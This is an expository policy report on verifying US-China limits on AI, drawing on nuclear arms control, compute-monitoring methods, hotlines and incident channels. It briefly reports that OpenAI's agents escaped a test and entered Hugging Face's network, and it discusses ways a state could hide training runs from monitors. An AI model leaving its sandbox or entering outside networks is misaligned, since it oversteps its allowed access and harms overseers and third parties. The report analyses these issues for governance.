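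A general limit at least avoids the question that troubled Jervis's successors, because it treats a hospital's training run and an army's alike. But MIRI's agreement would also have to restrict what researchers work on and publish, because a better training method is useful to anyone with chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets anyone study nuclear physics, which is of little use for a bomb without uranium or plutonium.

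## Verifying limits on AI

A ban on large training runs is of little use to a government that can't tell whether its rival is obeying it. Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, and nuclear inspectors have more than 50 years' experience of it. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) argues that people who apply that experience to AI often confuse safeguards with arms-control verification. In safeguards, the IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear industry isn't supplying a weapons programme. In arms-control verification, rival states check each other's weapons under rules that they negotiate for each treaty. An American-Chinese limit on AI would be arms control between rivals, but it would have to cover a huge civilian industry, as safeguards do.

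### How inspectors check nuclear promises

Nuclear agreements combine a few basic methods, which Baker (2023) reviews in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

| Method | How it works | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and radar | Each side photographs the other's territory and tracks its missile tests | Extra silos, new plants, tests of banned missiles |
| Data exchanges | Each state reports its missiles or nuclear material, site by site | Reports that contradict each other or the evidence |
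| On-site inspections | Inspectors count, weigh and measure items and take samples | Missing items and dummies |
| Seals and cameras | Inspectors seal containers and film storage rooms | Removal of material between visits |
| Monitoring of factory exits | Inspectors live beside a missile plant and check large loads as they leave | Production of a banned missile |
| Challenge inspections | Inspectors visit a suspicious place that the state did not declare | Secret plants, from traces of uranium or plutonium |
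| Explosion sensors | About 300 stations record shock waves and airborne particles | Nuclear tests |

Even a false declaration helps, because a detailed lie is easier to expose than a vague one. If Russia reports how many missiles it has at each base, a visit to one base can disprove the report, whereas a national total would be hard to check. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a large quantity of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as filtering acid. The IAEA noted this contradiction when it reported that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

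The IAEA accounts for nuclear material by having plant operators record the uranium and plutonium that enter, leave and stay in each plant. Its inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, looking for the loss of a "significant quantity", the amount they treat as roughly enough for one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, quotes the agency's warning that these figures allow for manufacturing losses and are not critical masses.

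The IAEA also aims for inspectors to detect a loss within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if either is still in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts if it had prepared everything else in advance.

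Accounting alone can't meet these goals at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could disappear within the margin of error. Seals and cameras help detect removals that accounting would miss.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each type: IAEA safeguards with challenge inspections, the later American-Russian treaties, and the network of explosion sensors. But he counts only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and successful cheating would not appear in the record. Weaker systems did fail. Iraq came close to building a bomb before 1991 despite regular inspections, because inspectors concentrated on the sites it had declared. Ruling out secret sites is still harder than checking declared ones. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material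 was in peaceful use in 75 states, but for 61 others under the same strengthened rules it could conclude this only for declared material, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Detecting a violation does not necessarily save a treaty. The United States found a Russian missile that it said broke the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, failed to get Russia to give up the missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

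### The price of access

Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that exploiting what they learned would benefit them more than keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

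In their model, a state that could arm in secret will comply if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the cheat loses when the agreement collapses, G is its gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. (This version leaves out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs.)

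With S = 20, G = 100, k = 2 and λ = 0.1, monitors have to detect at least a third of attempts. If the weapon is quicker to build and λ is 0.2, they have to detect about 88 per cent. Suppose monitors could not catch more than 60 per cent of attempts without access that also exposed dangerous secrets. The two states could then agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. AI resembles the faster weapon, because leads in AI last only months.

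Iraq shows how the trade-off can lead to war. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it still obstructed inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI company might likewise turn inspectors away only to protect its training methods.

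Inspections that expose a state's weakness can harm it as much as those that expose its strength. Between the world wars, Britain accepted limits on battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but resisted inspections of its land and air forces. One minister feared that inspections would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard" and weaken Britain's promise to defend France.

Better inspection design can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", but later realised it could not accept the same access to its own factories. The INF Treaty instead gave each side continuous access to one production site. At the Soviet site, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones.

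### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

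Seismology could not settle the dispute, as a simple calculation shows. If there are 50 unexplained tremors in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random, three inspections have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If better instruments left only ten tremors unexplained, those chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent. A government might accept even a 6 per cent chance if it expected a secret test to bring little benefit, or reject even a 70 per cent chance if it feared the benefit would be large.

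Opponents of the ban also pointed out that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but supporters emphasised how difficult it would have been to dig such a cavity without leaving other signs. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground, where tests were the only kind that needed inspections.

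### Tracking the chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), verification would require checking that companies have described their declared work truthfully, that this work followed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that no large data centre is missing from the declarations. A cheat would exploit whichever check was weakest. The tools proposed for these checks are at very different stages of development.

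| Method | In use now | Prototype or published design | Still an idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Sales records and outside estimates | Detailed proposals for tracking from the factory | An international register of AI chips |
| Location checks | Optional software for some chips | Checks built into the chip | Checks that a hostile government can't fake |
| Power monitoring | Ordinary meters | Detection of training, tested in simulation | Trusted meters in a rival's data centres |
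| Network monitoring | Commercial taps | A design that fingerprints all traffic | A tap that both governments trust |
| Secure logging on chips | Security features in commercial chips | Pilot safety tests that protect company secrets | Logs reliable enough for a treaty |
| Re-running training | Restarts from saved copies | Research protocols | A shared cluster for checking frontier models |
| Cryptographic proofs | Proofs for small computations | Proofs of training for small models | A proof for a frontier model |
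| Inspectors and whistleblowers | Both, in other industries | Draft rules in treaty proposals | An AI inspectorate with access to both countries |

One possible limit is a ban on undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

A chip registry would record each AI chip as it left the factory and every later sale or move. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers in a data centre with the register, as they once did with missiles. The difficulty is the chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If those chips matched the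 ones in the example, they would be enough for 34 forbidden runs at once.

Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted computer sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the computer. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

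### Watching a declared data centre

A power meter shows roughly how much work a data centre's chips are doing in total, but a forbidden run could be a small part of that total. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents could complete the example run in under two days, less than 0.5 per cent of their work in a year. An inspector who knew the year's total to within 1 per cent could miss the run, just as IAEA accountants could miss ten bombs' worth of plutonium.

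Inspectors could look for signs of AI training in a data centre's power use. During training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this pattern even as its timing drifts. On simulated data with two power readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs that an operator had passed off as ordinary customer use, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

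They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and the only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle enormously. At its strongest, this hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. If this holds at full size, the run in the example would need between 56,000 and 106,000 chips instead of 29,000.

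The main weakness is that the power data were simulated. Under a treaty, each false alarm could also become a diplomatic dispute. The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, so testing each of 500 data centres once a day would produce a false alarm about every other day.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current that individual chips draw and compares it with the patterns expected from the work their owner has declared. The check was reliable when the reference patterns covered all the declared work, but it failed when they left some out. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, not that it is training, and undeclared work unrelated to AI set off the alarm almost constantly.

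Network taps could show whether the data passing through a data centre matched its declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would compute a hash of all the traffic entering and leaving. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The company would keep the data, and inspectors could later ask it to show that its declared work produced the same hashes. The device would not check whether the declared work was allowed. Taps between the chips inside a data centre would reveal more, but they would be harder to install and to keep secure.

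Chips could also record their own activity. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could keep a signed log. Confidential Computing lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and reveal only the result. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built versions of it or announced plans to, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test safety without exposing a company's secrets. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could hack today's versions. China and the United States would also have little reason to trust logs from chips designed in the other country.

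### Checking a declared run

A company that declared a training run could save copies of the model at regular intervals and record the data and code it used between them. Inspectors could then pick some of the intervals at random, repeat the calculations and check whether they got the same weights. If the company had used different data or trained for longer than it said, the results would not match.

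Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the company has falsified 50 of them. If inspectors re-run 60, they have a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false interval. If the company has falsified only ten, the chance falls to 46 per cent. Re-running 6 per cent of the 10²⁶ operations would take about 1,700 chips for 100 days, in a cluster that neither side could tamper with. Chips don't always give the same result for the same calculation, so inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a company could try to hide falsified work within them.

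Baker and colleagues combine this method with power meters. Re-running part of the declared work shows how much power it should use, so inspectors can estimate much more accurately how much undeclared work could be hidden in the total power use.

Cryptographic proofs could make the re-run unnecessary. Lawfare describes techniques that could let a country prove it had run the right code on the right private data while showing its rival only the result. These techniques would largely remove the trade-off between transparency and security for declared work. But producing a proof has so far taken far more computing than the work it covers, and even a perfect proof of a declared run would not reveal undeclared ones.

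*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares hardware mechanisms by how ready they are and how well they suit a treaty. Most of those best suited to verifying compliance with a treaty still need research or are speculative, while those that governments could use today would be of limited help.

### People who know

Inspectors and whistleblowers need no new technology. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering as separate layers of verification. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family dispute. A whistleblower programme would need to protect people from their government as well as their employer.

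The odds that an insider exposes a secret project depend on how many people know about it. If each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a project known to 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one known to 20 has an 18 per cent chance. As AI takes over more of the coding and research, a state might need fewer people for a secret run, so this layer of verification could weaken while the technical layers improve.

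### Splitting, slowing and hiding a run

Satellites can generally detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A developer could draw less attention by using a site just below that size, but the run in the example could then take 290 days instead of 100. If leads in the race last six months, that delay might erase most of the advantage.

A developer could try to hide a training run of 10²⁶ operations by splitting it across several sites. Ten sites with 2,900 chips each could finish in about 100 days if they could exchange results efficiently enough. Each site would be hard to recognise, but every extra one would add to the risk of discovery. If watchers had a 10 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. A developer could also declare the run as ten separate runs of 10²⁵ operations, each continuing from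 the last. Treaty drafters could prevent this by applying the limit to all the operations that went into a model.

Anyone hiding a training run would have to evade only the meters and taps at a declared data centre, or only the satellites at a secret site.

Better training methods make every kind of cheating easier. If governments lower a compute limit to account for these methods, inspectors have to find smaller sites. The table shows what happens if the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

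| Years from now | Chips needed for 100 days | What a hidden site would look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | A building with a very large cooling plant |
| 1 | 9,600 | About the smallest that satellites reliably detect |
| 3 | 1,100 | A building with chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 4 | 360 | Four 12-metre containers |

The number of places to search grows as well. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail before the other parts of verification do. Even today, they can't rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their satellite figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

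For this reason, Baker and colleagues don't expect verification to prevent dangerous AI indefinitely. They see it as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, takes three warnings from the history of arms control and argues that, for AI, the problems they describe make one another worse. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them, but would not limit how capable their AI becomes.

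His first warning is about the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors who check a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and which data centres do military work.

Better monitoring can also make spying easier. Even a series of results marked only "compliant" might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined it with satellite images and hiring records. Kimpson's power meters would record when training started and how often it stopped. A government also has to worry about what future AI could extract from data its rival stores today.

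The last warning, that technical evidence can't determine how much verification is enough, comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. It fits the dispute of 1963. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat and demand more checks.

These problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more uncertainty. Hawks in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology may therefore leave less room for agreement.

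The INF Treaty is evidence that governments can escape this loop. Negotiators asked for less access and found a sensor that checked one thing and revealed little else, and both sides came to see the risk of spying as mild. Daley's main recommendation follows the same principle, which he calls filterability. Monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the monitors collected and kept. He admits nobody knows whether this can work for AI against a hostile government. He also wants experts from both sides to test ways of cheating beforehand, so that opponents can't present each one as a new discovery.

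Inspectors would also have to detect a forbidden run quickly. If they discover it only after the developer has trained and copied the model, Daley writes, the system "provides information, not a warning". The IAEA's one-month detection goal would be too slow for a run that a company could finish in two days, so inspectors would have to monitor the largest data centres continuously.

### The concentrated supply chain

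Optimists reply that the makers of AI chips are few and easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and in the worst case governments could stop production.

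Counting chips as they leave the factory is the best answer to Daley's loop, because the count reveals almost nothing about what a laboratory does with them. This method is the AI equivalent of monitoring the exits of a missile plant. Once tracking covered every factory, searches for hidden sites would only need to find chips made before then.

But the chain is mostly in countries friendly to the United States, and China is building its own, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be the hardest part politically.

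Some advocates think that verifying limits on AI mainly requires better technology. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* credits verification technology for much of the success of nuclear agreements. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Coe and Vaynman's cases partly support this view, since they attribute the success of SALT, after the failure of the 1964 freeze, to better satellites. Panda and McKeon, however, say that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. The 1963 negotiations support them, since the negotiators relied on the same seismology but disagreed about the number of inspections.

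Politics and verification technology also develop at different speeds. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty's verification system. Baker expects hardware checks on AI to become about as manageable as nuclear inspections were, but only if researchers develop the methods in advance and governments start with a limited system that they can expand. The stronger nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of its intermediate-range missiles before its long-range ones.

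## Hotlines, notifications and other confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their capabilities. Schelling and Halperin's broad definition of arms control would include them, but most specialists now treat them separately. Because they set no limits, they need hardly any verification. A state that secretly breaks a missile limit gains missiles, but one that ignores a hotline gains little, and its rival finds out the first time a call goes unanswered.

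Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the current American-Chinese talks on AI as confidence-building measures. The talks would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them, and they have no means of enforcement.

### What the superpowers set up

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in English. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and had it running by the end of August. It linked teleprinters, not telephones, because written messages leave time for translation and thought. It required only a cable, a backup radio link, and staff at both ends who exchanged test messages around the clock.

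The hotline's first serious use came in the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. The hotline was less useful in December 1979, when President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, who had killed its leader two days before his reply.

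In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each side promised to tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised advance notice of any test missile that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

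Governments were less willing to send a notice when it would have embarrassed them. In November 1979 a training programme made American computers show a Soviet attack, and Brezhnev complained to Carter after the press reported the false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The Soviet Union kept this secret, and it became public only in the 1990s.

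The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks, but it didn't limit how many ships either navy had. Officers from the two navies met each year to go through complaints, usually without publicity. In 1985 the American navy secretary said incidents were far less common than they had been in the 1960s and early 1970s.

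The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988 to exchange routine notices. Under an agreement signed that year, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range missile launch, including the launch area and expected point of impact. The centers also handled more than 25,000 notices under New START. When Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in 2023, it promised to keep giving notice of launches, perhaps because it gave up almost nothing by doing so and protected itself from a mistaken response.

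A government can receive a correct notice and fail to pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch.

In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres to computer attacks, which makes the centres the nearest precedent for an AI incident channel. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election.

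### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Chinese officials have often not answered in a crisis. After American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin took about a week to accept a call from President Clinton. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats tried for hours to reach a senior Chinese official. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. His ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

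Specialists give several reasons for this. Chinese officials can't easily speak before the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position, and an officer who answers the phone may have no authority to say anything. Beijing also treats contact as a sign of good relations and withdraws it to show displeasure. It cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and it suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan in 2024. Some Chinese officials also object that crisis communication lets American forces operate close to China's coast with less fear of an accident, and compare it to a seat belt for a reckless driver.

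Planned notices have worked better than urgent communication. In September 2024 China told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test into the Pacific. Officials could approve that message calmly, days ahead. A channel for AI incidents would require Chinese officials to communicate quickly about something unexpected and embarrassing, which they have found hardest.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

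American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

That statement covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still produce the warning or recommendation a president relied on. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though they have made no formal commitment against one.

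According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), the United States and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The proposal excluded chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) describes these discussions as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

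Trump and Xi approved the plan at the White House later that week. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the talks to systems far beyond human ability.

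The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, but it is unclear whether a separate session was held. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. It reports only that Xi called for cooperation on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

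The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, saying both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account contains no such pledge, and more than a week later *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how it would work. Since humans are already involved in launching any major operation, both armed forces could probably comply without changing anything.

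Lonergan, writing before the summit, saw a basis for such talks because both countries worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions even as they compete. China also worries about the security of Communist Party rule. She thinks the Cold War record helps somewhat in judging the prospects for talks, but that today's politics and technology bring new difficulties and opportunities.

Perry World House is more hopeful about the narrower subject of AI in nuclear forces. It proposes using the diplomatic momentum on AI to revive nuclear risk reduction, and has begun a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington could accept. It expects agreements to last longer than the speed of AI progress suggests, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Commercial AI may help, since companies' testing standards are already partly public and negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret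 programmes. The argument is good for military AI but applies less well to incidents at AI companies, whose newest systems can cause trouble abroad before any army has adopted them.

### What an incident notice would have to say

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Bessent had also given no start date.

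If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese ministry's network, as OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's in July 2026, a useful notice would need to answer several questions.

| Question | Why Beijing needs the answer | Why the sender might hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks did the agents enter, and when? | To find them and remove them | It reveals weaknesses that American spies might want to use |
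| Are they still running, and can the company stop them? | To decide whether to disconnect other systems | It admits a loss of control |
| What task did they have? | To tell an accident from an attack | It exposes the company's research |
| Did any official order or know about it? | To decide whether to retaliate | Few officials can speak for every agency |
| How certain is all this? | To know how far to rely on it | It may look evasive |

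The timing of a warning may matter more than its detail. Suppose that Beijing, on finding the agents, would see an even chance that Washington had sent them, before considering whether it had been warned. Suppose also that an innocent American government would have warned Beijing before the discovery 60 per cent of the time, and a guilty one 5 per cent. An early warning would then lower the chance of a deliberate attack to 8 per cent, and the lack of one would raise it to 70 per cent, so an incident channel can make silence look more suspicious. A notice sent after the discovery would be weak evidence of guilt or innocence, because either government would have reason to send one.

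These odds depend on how quickly the company tells its own government. The channel would make much less difference if companies were so slow that an innocent government could warn Beijing in time in only 10 per cent of cases. The chance of a deliberate attack would then be 33 per cent after an early warning and 51 per cent without one.

The 1971 agreement covered nuclear weapons that each government owned, so its own soldiers would be the first to learn of an accident. In an AI accident, a company's engineers would know first, and its lawyers might worry that admitting it would help people sue the company. California passed a law in 2025 that gave large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Fifteen days is far too long for an incident channel between governments. China's cybersecurity rules require companies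 to report within hours, so Beijing may hear about incidents sooner, but senior officials would still need to approve a message to Washington.

One solution is to legally require companies to report within hours and guarantee that nobody could use the report against them in court. The channel's staff would also need authority to send a short provisional notice before their leaders agree on an explanation. Companies could also warn the victim directly, though a Chinese ministry might hesitate to trust a message from an American laboratory.

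EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes a channel between the two governments that covers incidents involving each country's own models. This leaves a gap for open-weight models, because if criminals in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model, perhaps nobody in China would know there was anything to report.

The threshold for sending a notice is also hard to set. If it is too high, the line will be idle for years and its staff will have no practice. If it is too low, notices of minor breaches could flood the receiving office. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers managed heavy traffic by using standard forms for predictable events. An AI channel could start similarly, with test messages and notices of planned exercises. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for building a habit of talking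 before an emergency, and China's record in crises supports their argument.

### Helping a rival avoid accidents

Governments have sometimes gone beyond warnings and helped a rival make its weapons safer. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has examined when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with other nuclear powers.

The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a warhead. In 1962 American officials publicly described the idea so that the Soviet Union would hear of it. After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years to protect nuclear material. China showed interest in the locks in the 1990s, but the United States refused to share them, and contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories broke down amid accusations of Chinese espionage. After 2001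 the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, but again withheld the locks.

Ding argues that how easily rivals can share safety methods depends on the technology as well as the politics. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, but sharing complex safety technology requires experts from both sides to work together closely, which takes trust and may expose secrets.

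Some AI safety methods are riskier to share than others. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Companies have already published many such methods, so sharing those reveals nothing new. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share, because a good test of whether a model can help make a virus may itself contain information that would help someone make one.

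Unlike locks on nuclear warheads, AI safety methods can make the technology they protect more powerful. Training that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and a better military tool. In Stafford and colleagues' model, both rivals may also take more risks once the technology seems safer. The best candidates for sharing are therefore methods that detect problems without improving the AI, such as ways to notice when an agent has left its test environment.

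### Talking while racing

Safety talks can let a government look responsible while it races to build AI as fast as it can, and they can weaken demands for binding limits. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

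Supporters can reply that confidence-building measures were never meant to end a race. The United States and the Soviet Union added thousands of warheads after setting up their hotline in 1963, yet it was still useful in 1967. Bessent similarly says that the pledge on military AI has nothing to do with competition. The talks may also help the side that distrusts them, since the former officials Chow cites expect them to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

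This reply is convincing as long as nobody treats the talks as a substitute for limits. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked in September whether the American-Chinese dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel. The Chinese argument about seat belts is harder to answer. If a channel halved the chance that any one incident would escalate, but both governments then tolerated twice as many incidents, the danger would be no lower.

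Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could name the officials who will run the incident channel and set a date for the first test message, and neither step would slow AI development in either country. If they don't, it will be harder to dismiss the suspicion that the talks are mainly for show.

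## Unilateral restraint and reciprocated steps

Hotlines don't limit arms, and treaties that do can take years to negotiate. The START treaty of 1991 took nine years. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood described another way to limit weapons. One side would publicly take a small step of restraint and invite the other to do the same. He called the method Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT), and thought of it as an arms race in reverse.

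### Osgood's rules

Osgood believed that each superpower saw almost everything the other did as hostile and would dismiss a single friendly gesture as a trick. He therefore wrote rules for a series of gestures that would be convincing without being dangerous.

1. Announce each step in public beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
2. Carry it out on schedule, whatever the rival has or hasn't promised.
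3. Invite the rival to respond in some form, but don't make the step conditional on a response.
4. Choose steps that the rival can check.
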